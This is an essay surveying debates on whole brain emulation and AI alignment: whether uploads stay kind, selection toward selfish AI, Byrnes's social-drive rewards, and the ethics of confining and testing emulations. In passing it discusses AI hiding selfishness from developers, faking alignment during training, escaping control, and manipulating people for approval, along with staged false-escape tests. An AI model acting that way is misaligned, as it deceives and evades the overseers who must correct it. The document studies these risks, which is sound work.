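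A lasting disposition to be kind could begin as a strategy, since sincerely kind people win others' trust more easily. *Benevolence* also mentions a moral shift, described by Kant, in which people who help others as a means to an end learn to value helping for its own sake. The entry considers such a shift unlikely in a powerful AI, because an agent that changes its goals becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. Cannon finds this unconvincing, since people and even existing programs have competing goals whose influence changes with the situation. His reply applies especially well to an emulation, who would have a person's conflicting motives. However, an emulation whose goals can shift in this way could also become less kind.

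The remaining possibility is that intelligence alone leads an agent to value human welfare. According to Cannon, Fox objects that humans can survive in only a tiny fraction of possible arrangements of matter, so most goals would be bad for them. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung rejects the reply that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who recognises them must feel some motivation to act on them. He expects a superintelligent system with harmful final goals would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement.

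An emulation would start out caring about some people, so Fox and Shulman's argument gives no reason to think she would be malevolent. It does undermine the hope that extra thinking would reliably make her kinder. Evidence from people is mixed. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* and Tyshko (2020), in *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*, report studies that support this hope, while Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports one that doesn't. All three compare ordinary people who differ in intelligence, whereas a speedup gives a mind more time without making it more intelligent.

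### Whether selection would make software minds selfish

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that competition would make AI selfish even if nobody wanted that. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument and replies to it. Hendrycks's argument begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, those differences must cause some to survive and reproduce more than others, and their descendants must inherit the relevant traits.

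None of the conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. They differ from one another, companies keep and copy some more than others, and new versions resemble old ones. In nature, such a process usually produces selfish behaviour. Kinship and reciprocity create exceptions, but Hendrycks doubts that either would make advanced AI cooperate with humans. AI could also pass through many generations very quickly.

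Boudry and Friederich answer that Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many meek, obedient breeds, partly because breeders killed dogs that attacked people. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but Boudry and Friederich think it is crucial to whether AI will be selfish. On their account, AI is domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction by deciding which systems to develop, release and discard. Domestication doesn't make AI safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill.

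Boudry and Friederich add that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and an accident can ruin a company's reputation. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than an aeroplane and its engineers understand it less well. But farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without understanding inheritance, although sometimes with bad results, such as poisonous potatoes.

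This reply is fairly persuasive about AI that humans design, but less so about emulations. An emulation would start with a mind that natural selection had already shaped, including a human's ambition and fear of death. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an intelligent AI might work out what its breeders wanted and hide its selfishness from them. They object that this argument assumes the selfishness it tries to explain. Assuming that an emulation is selfish is not circular, because people are selfish to some degree. Most people also already know how to make a good impression on an employer.

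The comparison with airlines also depends on who gets hurt. Passengers who choose an unsafe airline risk their own lives, but a company that hires ruthless emulations may mainly harm other people. Pressure to make emulations safe would therefore have to come largely from the law.

Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it competed in a truly Darwinian way. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time could become as selfish as Hendrycks fears, although intelligent systems might instead plan their own development. Emulations could reach this state without escaping. If the law let them own property and pay for their own copies, as Hanson suggests to protect them from enslavement, they would control their own reproduction.

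### Whether uploads could police one another

Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, argues that uploads would not be aligned with humans, or even with each other, because humans are not aligned with one another. He cites the invention of locks and law enforcement as evidence. He thinks that wanting what is good for someone else is unusual enough to have its own name, love, and that even very good parents keep some self-interest. In his view, a truly aligned agent would have none and would want to survive only to keep helping people.

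Dearnaley accepts that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, and the law can restrain them because their abilities are ordinary. An upload who could copy, speed up and improve herself would be much harder to restrain. He takes the record of autocrats as a warning about how such a person might behave, though he admits that they may be a biased sample. He doubts that a virtual palace would satisfy her, because dictators also want admiration and control over how others live. He would ban most of an upload's extra abilities or allow them only under conditions, such as giving up mental privacy or being supervised by an aligned AI more intelligent than any upload. People would therefore have to solve AI alignment first.

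His standard for alignment is very high, and societies manage with people who fall far short of it. So his argument shows only that good character can't replace outside restraints once an upload has extraordinary abilities, not that an upload with ordinary abilities would be dangerous. His remedy also leaves uploads little role in making AI safe, since anyone who could build the supervising AI would already have solved that problem.

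In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth doesn't rely on human goodness in general, and he doubts that "human values" exist. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and would protect the original from danger. His evidence is mostly introspection, as he believes that, as an emulation, he would feel attached to his original.

In the comments, a reader described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and said a perfect copy of this person would be dangerous to everyone else. Wyeth answered that this is a smaller risk than unaligned AI. He argued that if some of the ten or more people he proposed uploading turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others could band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

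The calculations on reciprocity give this some support. Uploads who run at the same speed can meet often, remember cheaters and punish them promptly. But they would need to stay roughly equal. If one of ten uploads secretly made 20 copies of himself, the other nine would be outnumbered. Another reader worried that people would run emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them. Those emulations couldn't threaten a revolt, as citizens under a bad government can. Wyeth replied that nobody can predict how such a society would turn out, and that the aim is to be among the early emulations and shape its rules.

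Policing among uploads would protect humans only if the uploads wanted it to. They could keep the peace among themselves and still agree to take the land humans live on.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, raised the possibility that human values, which developed in ordinary life, may fail far outside it, much as a machine-learning system can fail on data unlike its training data. A taste for sugar served people well when sugar was scarce, but makes many of them ill now that it is plentiful. Similarly, an upload with the resources of a whole galaxy might follow her conscience and do something terrible, or waste most of what she controlled. Policing can't solve this problem, because everyone's values might fail in the same way.

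Choosing the first uploads for their ability at philosophy would reduce this risk, but Wei Dai expected many people to object that such a group would be unrepresentative. It would probably include a far larger share of atheists than the public does. He also asked why the first uploads would upload everyone else once they had power. Wyeth couldn't promise that they would, but said he would probably upload many rationalists, members of the community around the forum, rather than take sole control.

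Their priorities also differ. Wyeth mainly wants to stop AI from killing everyone, and worries less about wasting 10% or 20% of humanity's potential. Wei Dai would rather pause AI for decades to work on the philosophical problems, and considers uploading carefully chosen people somewhat acceptable but a lot scarier than a pause. Wyeth thinks good government could prevent extreme cruelty among emulations, but concedes that humanity's record is poor, since it has factory farms despite its laws against animal cruelty.

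Factory farming supports Wei Dai's worry more than Wyeth's answer. Most people dislike cruelty to animals, yet they tolerate it on a huge scale when the victims are out of sight and can't retaliate. Humans living alongside uploads that ran a thousand times faster might be almost as powerless as farm animals, but they could plead their case to minds that remembered being human.

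## Incomplete brain copies and AI built with human social drives

A faithful upload would at least remember being human, but a program that reproduced only some of the brain's parts might have much of a person's ability without the person's concern for others. Such partial emulations could arise by accident, if a project to copy a whole person stalled or someone else took over its results, or engineers could leave parts out on purpose. Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, wants to give AI the drives behind human kindness without the ones behind spite, though he expects this to fail.

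### Why partial copies would come first

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good. In its view, AI with the wrong goals will probably kill everyone, and an uploaded person who could think fast and improve their own mind might prevent it. But it argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

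Some parts of the brain are far easier to copy than others, so researchers will have working versions of the easy parts long before the hard ones. Any emulation as capable as a person must include the parts that make human brains powerful, and these may well work before the parts that make people humane. AI developers could then enlarge the powerful parts and train them for their own purposes, which they are better equipped to do than neuroscientists. This training wouldn't supply the missing concern for people. 80,000 Hours lists the same danger among the drawbacks of emulation research, though it adds that emulations of simple animals would give society some warning.

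The post counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation, because developers might build a new kind of AI from many copies of it. One commenter suggested emulating flies first, then mice, then small primates, arguing that a mouse emulation would stay harmless however long it ran. The author replied that someone else could enlarge the emulated mouse cortex by copying it many times, then train the result. A human brain has about as many neurons as 1,200 mouse brains. Nobody knows whether the enlarged cortex would learn as a human's does, but it would have whatever goals its trainers gave it.

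A project might try to avoid the danger by leaving out the update rules, which learning depends on. The author agrees this would be safer but doubts anyone would want the result, because language models can already do most of what a mind that can't learn could do. The author also thinks a project that shared nothing until it had a complete person would be very unlikely to stay secret for the many years it would need.

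### Filling gaps with machine learning

A tempting way to finish an incomplete copy is to train the missing parts. Suppose a team has a good map of a woman's brain and good equations for its fast signals, but doesn't know how her synapses store lasting memories. It tries thousands of possible learning rules and keeps the one that makes the emulation best at learning Spanish. That rule may be nothing like the one in her brain. It might also change how quickly the emulation forgives an insult or grows fond of a new colleague, traits the team never tested.

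The post argues that each repair of this kind weakens the case for trusting the emulation, because people would trust it for being human and the trained parts are not. Training a program to be useful is also much easier than training it to be human in the right way. The repaired emulation might pass for the original for half a minute and then become steadily stranger as it learned.

This argument doesn't depend on theft, so it applies even to a careful team that keeps its work private. Some trained parts might be harmless even if slightly wrong, such as a rule for recognising colours. But nobody knows which parts of the brain a person's decency depends on, so the team couldn't tell which gaps were safe to fill.

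### How much the research would speed up AI

The memo on whether emulation is worth funding as a safety measure estimates this risk. It considers an extra $100 million spent on emulation before AI reaches human level.

- Neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI. Of 20 major advances in deep learning, the memo counts two that owe a lot to neuroscience, five that owe a little and 13 that owe nothing.
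- The $100 million equals about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience.
- Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so AI would arrive about 0.8 days sooner. The memo's range runs from 0.2 to 4 days.

The memo also allows for a single large discovery. If neuroscience had a 20% chance each decade of finding something that advanced AI by five years, its contribution would rise from 3% to 10%, and the same $100 million would bring AI forward by about two and a half days.

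These figures are reassuring about a modest grant, but the post is about projects that come close to success, which would cost billions. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion would bring AI forward by 77 days. The estimate also assumes emulation research is no more likely than other relevant neuroscience to reveal how people learn, although a successful project would have to reproduce human learning. The post agrees that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists yet understand.

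Another reply is that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from brains, so stolen parts would hardly matter. The author answers that this would undermine the case for emulation as well. If an upload could do something decisive that AI can't, building one would put that ability into a computer, where developers could take it. If AI could already do it, nobody would need the upload. This answer overlooks that people might want an upload for its motives rather than for any special ability. But the upload would then have to be worth its cost, which the memo puts at 40 to 200 times that of a human professional.

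The two analyses conflict most sharply over a worldwide halt to AI, the scenario in which early investment is most valuable according to the memo. The post's author thinks that emulation research would then in effect be AI research and would erode the halt. If so, the by-products of emulation research would be most harmful during a halt, which is also when emulation would be most useful.

### A company looking for the brain's algorithm

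At least one company, Flourish, is openly trying to extract the brain's methods. It has raised about $500 million, according to the post, which quotes one of its neuroscientists saying he or she wants to collect data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm". In The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Flourish's founder, Thomas Reardon, argues that the brain can generalise, form abstractions and keep learning from very little data, all on about 20 watts. He thinks AI uses thousands of times more energy because of how engineers structure the models, not because of the chips.

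By this account, Flourish is building brain-like AI and has no plan to emulate anyone. Emulation would conflict with its interest in efficiency. The 20,000 GPUs in the memo's estimate would draw about 14 megawatts at 700 watts each, 700,000 times as much as the brain being copied. To get close to the brain's 20 watts, a company has to find out what the brain is computing and discard the rest. The abilities Reardon describes all belong to the learning subsystem, and an AI could have them without caring about anyone. Flourish's thesis may be wrong, but its funding shows that investors will pay for the kind of knowledge that the post's author fears emulation research would release.

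### The case for mapping the steering subsystem

Byrnes thinks one part of emulation research, connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring), would do more good than harm. He argued for it in 2023, and a long comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently also by him, defends it in detail. The comment accepts that a project to produce complete human emulations would probably be harmful, but argues that a wiring map would reveal little about the dangerous part of the brain and a lot about the useful part.

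The dangerous part is the cortex, which the comment describes as running much the same learning algorithm throughout. Anyone can study a small piece of it on a small grant, and researchers have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone. A map is also only a snapshot, so it might show what an animal knows but not how it works out something new.

The steering subsystem, by contrast, consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons that do different jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers describe about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate describing them all would take centuries. A map would show which groups were worth studying first. The comment adds that AI companies have little reason to produce this knowledge because they don't need it to build powerful AI, so people who care about safety will have to produce it themselves.

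The post's author doubts that the benefit would be large. People have often said they were accepting a small acceleration of AI in return for better safety, and the author thinks the results have been bad. The author compares the offer to a used-car lot, where one car may be a good deal but the buyer can't tell which. Research that is safe to publish may also avoid the hardest problem, which is whether a mind will keep its values once it can change itself.

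The argument about centuries of work is persuasive if the steering subsystem contains the source of human kindness. A map of that region alone would avoid much of the dispute, but the author's objection about publication applies to a map of the whole brain.

### How a reward could make someone care

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the brain's learning subsystem to a neural network that could learn almost anything, depending on what the steering subsystem rewards. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains how those rewards become desires.

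In Byrnes's account, a reward is a signal inside the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating triggers, not the cheese itself. After a reward, whatever the mouse had just been thinking of comes to seem good to it, and Byrnes calls this a desire. A desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting rewards.

This makes it hard to explain why anyone would worry about a friend in another country. Byrnes gives the example of a spider. Genes can build a circuit that recognises a large spider in view and sends a negative reward, but not one that recognises a spider behind the sofa, because no particular sight or sound indicates that it is there. If the brain responded only to spiders in view, a frightened person would learn to feel better by closing his eyes. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain also learns to predict when the circuit would fire, and that this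 prediction can trigger a real reward or punishment. The thought of the spider would then be unpleasant in itself, as would the thought of a distant friend in pain.

He suggests that one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four social rewards. Which one a person feels depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether the other person is thinking about them.

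| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to be pleased with me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis that Byrnes built from general principles of neuroscience and then checked against everyday experience, including his own feelings. He admits there could just as well have been several circuits. The account is most useful as a detailed guess about how concern for others might work, and some of its predictions are uncomfortable.

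### How sympathy leads to both compassion and cruelty

Byrnes describes sympathy reward in words, but it can be written roughly as

reward = p × f × a × v.

Here p is 1 if the observer is thinking of someone as a person and 0 if not, f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a is how important the person seems, and v is how they seem to feel, from −1 for misery to +1 for joy. Suppose a woman sees a colleague in distress. She thinks of him as a person and likes him, so p and f are both 1. If a is 0.5 and v is −0.8, her reward is −0.4. She can make this unpleasant feeling go away in several ways.

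| What she does | What changes | Her reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | −0.4 |
| Relieves his distress | v rises to 0 | 0 |
| Looks away, or sees him as a kind of machine | p falls to 0 | 0 |
| Tells herself that he is fine | v seems to be 0 | 0 |
| Decides that he hardly matters | a falls to 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Decides that he is an enemy | f becomes −1 | +0.4 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from Byrnes's account. Helping is no more rewarding than looking away, and it usually takes more effort. Turning against the colleague is more rewarding than either, because his pain then becomes pleasant. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, often by making up reasons without realizing it. He finds it puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and his explanation includes love, an anxiety that makes it hard to look away, and the pleasure of imagining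 that others would admire one's compassion.

If this is right, dehumanisation is one of the ways the machinery that produces compassion relieves discomfort, rather than a failure of that machinery. An AI with sympathy reward and a lot of time to think might become very good at finding reasons why some group's suffering doesn't matter.

Sympathy can also go wrong even when it works as intended. It gives people some motive to put an unhappy man into a machine that feeds him pleasant illusions, or to slip antidepressants into his drink, regardless of what he wants. It can lead someone to help the person in front of her even when that harms others she can't see. People can also manipulate a sympathetic person by convincingly faking distress.

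### Approval, pride and social norms

Approval reward usually stops people from drugging their unhappy friends. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives the example of a man and a woman called Zoe. When they are paying attention to each other, her pleasure feels good to him and her displeasure feels bad, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing.

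The same learned prediction that makes an unseen spider frightening lets him enjoy Zoe's approval when she isn't there. He can imagine how she would react, and with enough practice the imagined reaction becomes part of how he sees himself. He then feels proud of being honest even when he is alone. If the people he admires disapprove of queue-jumping, he feels ashamed to do it and annoyed when others do. Byrnes thinks much of what people call morality comes from this, along with blame-avoidance and the pursuit of status.

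He stresses that the imagined audience need not exist. Some people care how a cartoon character would judge them. The character can't actually approve of them, so their motive must be something other than a plan to get approval. This matters for safety because an AI that simply wanted as much approval as possible might brainwash humans into adoring it, while an AI proud of its honesty would have no reason to.

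But approval reward doesn't determine what people approve of. A boy whose heroes are violent can become proud of his violence by the same process that makes another boy proud of his kindness. Schadenfreude and provocation add to the danger, and Byrnes would leave both out of an AI. Leaving them out would remove the reward for an enemy's pain, but the AI could still look away from suffering or care about the approval of the wrong people.

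### Byrnes's own assessment

In 2026 Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* after spending four months on how to apply these ideas. He imagines that someone has already built powerful brain-like AI, that it is indifferent to people, and that other groups will catch up within a year or two at most. Its builders ask him what rewards to give it. He expects such a world to end in human extinction, and is looking for the plan least likely to fail.

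Sympathy reward alone would be disastrous, because a powerful AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap them to tables and give them heroin, or replace them with something that felt pleasure more efficiently. Approval reward should restrain such an AI by making it proud of respecting people's wishes. Byrnes argues that a suitable balance between the two must exist, because very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should affect the AI's behavior without dominating it. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and that he doesn't know the right setting. There may also be no single right setting, since a balance that works while an AI has little power could fail when it has more.

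Byrnes writes much of the essay as an argument between his pessimistic and optimistic sides. The pessimist notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught. He argues that a superintelligent AI could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so this fear would not deter it. The optimist replies that he also worries about being caught in lies that nobody would mind, and that he readily disagrees with people in public though he knows it annoys them. He says he fears failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being. Byrnes concludes that some virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the pride behind them develops in the right way.

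Byrnes describes two ways such pride might develop. A man may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who love it. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AI. An AI that sought a particular person's approval would more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest, because the approval depends on seeming honest. He prefers to start with an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. He thinks these led him to care so much about telling the truth, and could lead an AI to take pride in explaining things accurately.

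He therefore favours a design he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not change anything, and it would talk to people about how to protect the world from dangerous AI. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse. The AI will give poor advice if it cares too little about the future, and may escape and act on its own if it cares too much. He also suspects that the right advice would be drastic and unpopular, so people may ignore it.

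The step from curiosity to honesty is the weakest part of the plan. Byrnes is unsure how it works in people, and his main example is his own personality. Plenty of curious people are not especially honest. Even if curiosity does lead to honesty, an honest AI might not care what happened to people, so the plan would still need sympathy reward and the balance that nobody knows how to set. In a comment on the essay about Zoe, Byrnes writes that he didn't mean to suggest approval reward would definitely solve the problem.

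### When the world changes

Byrnes also doesn't know how long an AI should go on learning what is good. Suppose people train it by marking events as good or bad. If they never stop, new technology will eventually produce events that earn good marks for the wrong reasons. For instance, an AI that had learned to prevent complaints of pain might welcome a drug that stopped people from complaining but didn't relieve their pain. If they do stop, the AI's understanding will keep developing but its reactions will stay the same. It might not care about the suffering of software minds even after learning that they can suffer, because nobody had marked such a case before the training ended.

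He faces the same choice over values. If he makes some of them permanent, such as the belief that torture is wrong, the AI can't grow morally and may behave badly in situations that its fixed rules don't fit. If he makes none permanent, he can't predict what it will want. He finds both options unacceptable. Parents face the same problem with their children, but they can expect a child to have about as much power as everyone else.

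### Upbringing and the variety of people

Inborn drives are only part of what makes people kind. *Endogenous alignment*, a forum post that endorses Byrnes's approach, describes how, from about the age of one, children are taught to say please and not to hit. Adults use rewards and punishments, which work because children already have instincts that respond to them. Byrnes warns that human drives might produce different behaviour in an AI, because they have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed.

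A fast AI would be hard to bring up as a child is. If it thought 100 times faster than a person, it would live through an 18-year childhood in 66 days, but each second its teachers took to answer would feel like 100 seconds to it. Raising it at human speed would take 18 years, but Byrnes assumes that rivals are at most two years behind. It might learn much faster than a child, but nobody knows whether it could acquire a conscience faster.

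He suggests letting the AI watch many online videos and then talk to people. The videos could give it sympathy for the people in them, but not a wish for their approval, because those people aren't thinking about it. It would develop that wish only through live conversation, in which people reacted to its work. Its designers could use face-recognition software to choose whose approval counted, which would give them more control than parents have over whose approval matters to a teenager. The designers would then have great power over the AI's conscience, and they might choose themselves as the people whose approval it wanted.

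Developers would also have to decide whom the AI sympathised with. Human sympathy responds to faces, voices and touch, and extends to some animals but not others. Byrnes would tune an AI to care about people, so animals would benefit only through people's concern for them. Their welfare would then depend on human attitudes, which have allowed factory farming.

People with the usual drives and a normal upbringing still turn out very differently. Byrnes notes that they differ in how strongly they feel sympathy, and that some care about flies while others don't. Many people share his temperament, he adds, and still don't agree on everything. A designer who copied human drives perfectly could therefore expect an AI somewhere in the human range, which includes cruel people. She could run many trials and keep the kindest result, but she would be judging it before it had any power, and an AI that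 wanted her approval would be good at seeming kind.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether any of this is necessary, arguing that an AI's motives can be quite unlike a person's as long as it behaves safely whenever it actually has a chance to do serious harm. This is an easier target than a complete human conscience, and designers could aim for it without understanding the hypothalamus. But the essay acknowledges that this approach leaves familiar problems unsolved. An AI might find a harmful plan that its principles don't forbid, or pretend during training to share its trainers' goals. Human drives would not prevent either problem, since people also look for loopholes and hide their motives from employers.

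## Moral limits on controlling a human-derived mind

Developers who can't be sure of a program's motives can still restrict what it does. They can run it on a sealed computer, monitor its internal states, reset it, edit it, and delete the versions that misbehave. Doing the same to a human would mean imprisoning them, spying on their thoughts, erasing their memories, brainwashing them, and killing them. If a faithful emulation is a person, these methods wrong it too. A more accurate emulation's behaviour is easier to predict from the original person's, but these restraints are also harder to justify.

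### Why an emulation has a stronger claim than other software

An emulation's complaint of pain would be better evidence of what it feels than a language model's, because the emulation reproduces the processes that make a person complain, while the language model may only have learned what people in pain write. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues for the rights of AI that has humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering. A faithful emulation would have both, unless consciousness requires living tissue.

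In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) think it reasonable to put the chance that an emulation is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. They think any reasonable estimate of the chance that its interests matter as much as a human's is at least 1%, and they argue that even a 1% chance means harming it requires a justification. For comparison, airlines may not expose their passengers to anything like a 1% risk of serious harm. If a company put emulations through ten million subjective years of harmful testing, a 1% chance that they were people would mean an expected 100,000 years of harm to people.

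In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that a living brain may depend on quantum states that nobody can copy, whereas anyone can copy a program exactly, so deleting an emulation might not be like killing a human. He thinks this difference could provide workable moral rules without settling whether emulations are conscious. The physics is speculative, and the argument applies mainly to deletion, because having a backup does not relieve an emulation's suffering.

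### Sandberg's rule for uncertain cases

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed that researchers assume an emulated animal has the same mental properties as the real one, and treat it accordingly, unless they have evidence against this. Under this rule, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. A laboratory could give the emulation perfect pain relief by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain.

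Sandberg told Ars Technica, for *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that electrical activity that looked nothing like the real animal's might be evidence that an emulation was not conscious. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that it was unconscious, but this would worry him more because the model would be closer to a real brain.

The rule is easiest to apply to accurate emulations, but the first ones will probably be faulty. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists have engineered to have mental disabilities. The machines would experience their own defects, and no one on any ethics committee would represent them.

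Researchers who made faulty human emulations would take on a lasting obligation to them. Sandberg argues, in a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, that if doctors may not let a human patient die, researchers may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. They could end up with many "patients" who have no realistic hope of a cure. At $40,000 an hour, the memo's estimate for running one emulation at human speed, each would cost $350 million a year. Storing the emulations without running them would be far cheaper, but Sandberg is unsure whether researchers may do that while they try to make a better version.

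### What safety testing would do to Emma

Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma. A company named OpenMind builds her in about 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as a jumble and becomes coherent only after millions of subjective years of adjustment. OpenMind then tests and reshapes her for another ten million subjective years, which takes just under two years by the clock, before renting her out. Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while aligning a mind like hers, not to predict what will happen.

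Two of OpenMind's wrongs are creating Emma for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her, and deleting many versions of her along the way. It can't justify the deletions as self-defence, because most of those versions threatened nobody and OpenMind itself created any danger the others posed. Keeping backups would reduce the destruction, but someone would have to decide which versions to keep and make sure nobody ever deleted them.

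Emma also suffers. OpenMind uses fear and stress to discourage unwanted thoughts, and stages betrayals and bereavements to test whether she stays loyal. It could watch for brain states that correspond to pain in humans, but for much of her training Emma is in states that no human brain has been in. Disabling her capacity for pain might damage other abilities. The company would also have a stronger incentive to stop her from appearing to suffer than to stop her suffering.

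Deception, brainwashing and surveillance are harder to avoid, because the testing depends on them. To find out what Emma would do if she escaped, OpenMind has to make her believe she has. Resets make such deception easy. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* describes how researchers could tell some runs of a person that a claim is true and others that it is false, so that the same person served as both the experimental and control group.

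Staging false escapes is a practical problem as well as a moral one. An emulation who knows that her supervisors do this has little reason to believe a genuine offer from them, such as better conditions in return for admitting what she really wants. Her supervisors would then lose a peaceful way of dealing with her.

The other four wrongs are exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Emma works without pay, can't leave, isn't allowed to develop abilities that OpenMind considers dangerous, and has no say in the rules she lives under. Wages would help little if she couldn't refuse the work or spend the money. She would still be confined in a more pleasant virtual world. OpenMind could appoint a welfare officer to speak for her, but the officer would have no power over foreign customers or the law. Bradley and Saad add that Emma might suffer harms that humans can't imagine,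 so a company that had dealt with all ten wrongs would still have to show that it hadn't missed any others.

Bradley and Saad reject a defence OpenMind might offer, that Emma's life is good on the whole and that she would never have existed without the testing. They cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her later. Happiness for a later Emma also can't compensate an earlier one whom the company deleted.

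Another possible defence is necessity. A reader commenting on *3. Uploading* calls editing and controlling an upload immoral and dystopian, but would accept both if humanity were in desperate danger from AI that it couldn't align. Bradley and Saad don't rule out this defence in principle, but they point out that many atrocities began with a claim to serve the greater good. If every company mistreats its emulations because it fears that a rival will do so and win, the companies together create the race they fear.

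Emma is close to a worst case. A faithful copy of one willing adult would wake up coherent, with her own values, so her builders could skip the millions of years of shaping and avoid most of the suffering and brainwashing that would come with it. But they would still want to confine her, watch her and test her honesty, because they couldn't be sure the copy was accurate.

Bradley and Saad favour a worldwide moratorium until developers have a plan for both safety and ethical treatment, but they think it may be unrealistic. They also propose bans on some designs, funding for research on AI consciousness, legal protection, and a tax on owners. The tax would be calculated by multiplying the strength of the evidence that a system has moral interests by how badly its owner treats it. The evidence would be strong for an emulation, so its owner could reduce the tax only by treating it better.

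Legal protection could conflict with safety. In the Gizmodo article, George Dvorsky lists rights for emulations, including the rights to copy themselves, read their own source code and conceal their mental states. Each of these would remove a control that the people around an emulation might need, although protection from torture would not.

### Whether an emulation has a claim to a particular speed

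Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. The same should be true of harm. If police hold an emulation for a week while she runs at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000), she experiences about 19 years in custody. Pausing her would usually be kinder because she would experience no wait, although her friends would carry on without her.

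Sandberg argues that human rights depend on dealing with other people and institutions, which an emulation running much too fast or too slowly couldn't do. Emulations with human rights would therefore need access to real-time interaction and what he calls "I/O rights", a means of communicating with others. Hanson objects in *Random Rights Are Bad* that such rights take away options. He compares them to a law requiring every food truck to provide waiters and tablecloths, which would make the trucks close. If the cost of an emulation is proportional to its speed, requiring human speed would make an emulation that would otherwise run at a thousandth of that speed a thousand times more expensive, and far fewer such emulations would exist.

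A reader replied that emulations could waive the right, which would then restrain only people who create emulations to abuse them. That works if an emulation is free to refuse. Hanson's arithmetic also fits very slow emulations poorly, because the memo's 20,000 GPUs mainly hold the synapses in memory. Slowing the emulation down would save little unless its owner could move it to cheaper memory.

Running her at human speed would also suit her supervisors, since they could keep up with her. But if most other emulations ran at k = 1,000, she would be as isolated from them at k = 1 as humans would be, and Sandberg's argument would then support letting her run faster. A speed limit is therefore easier to defend if it applies to all emulations.

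### One vote among a thousand copies

Dearnaley's rule is to count the original biological person. However many copies she makes, they and the original, if she survives, share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. The rule prevents what Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, calls "ballot box stuffing".

Suppose hardware has become cheap, and a woman with $1 million lives in a town with 900 other voters. A brain scan kills her, and her estate starts 1,000 copies of her mind, which run at human speed for ten years.

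| Claim | On the first day | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | With a vote each, they would outvote the town by 1,000 to 900 | With one vote between them, 1,000 people who now disagree have the influence of one neighbour |
| Her savings | $1,000 each | Each also has her own earnings and debts |
| A fraud she committed before the scan | All remember committing it; sharing a five-year sentence gives each less than two days | All still remember it, but some have reformed and others haven't |
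| A fraud by one copy | None yet | Only that copy is guilty |
| Protection from torture | Each needs all of it | Each needs all of it |

The rule works well for votes on the first day, when the copies have the same opinions and would otherwise gain power by multiplying. It becomes less fair as they diverge. By the tenth year one may be a nurse who wants higher taxes and another a landlord who doesn't, and sharing a vote denies both a proper say.

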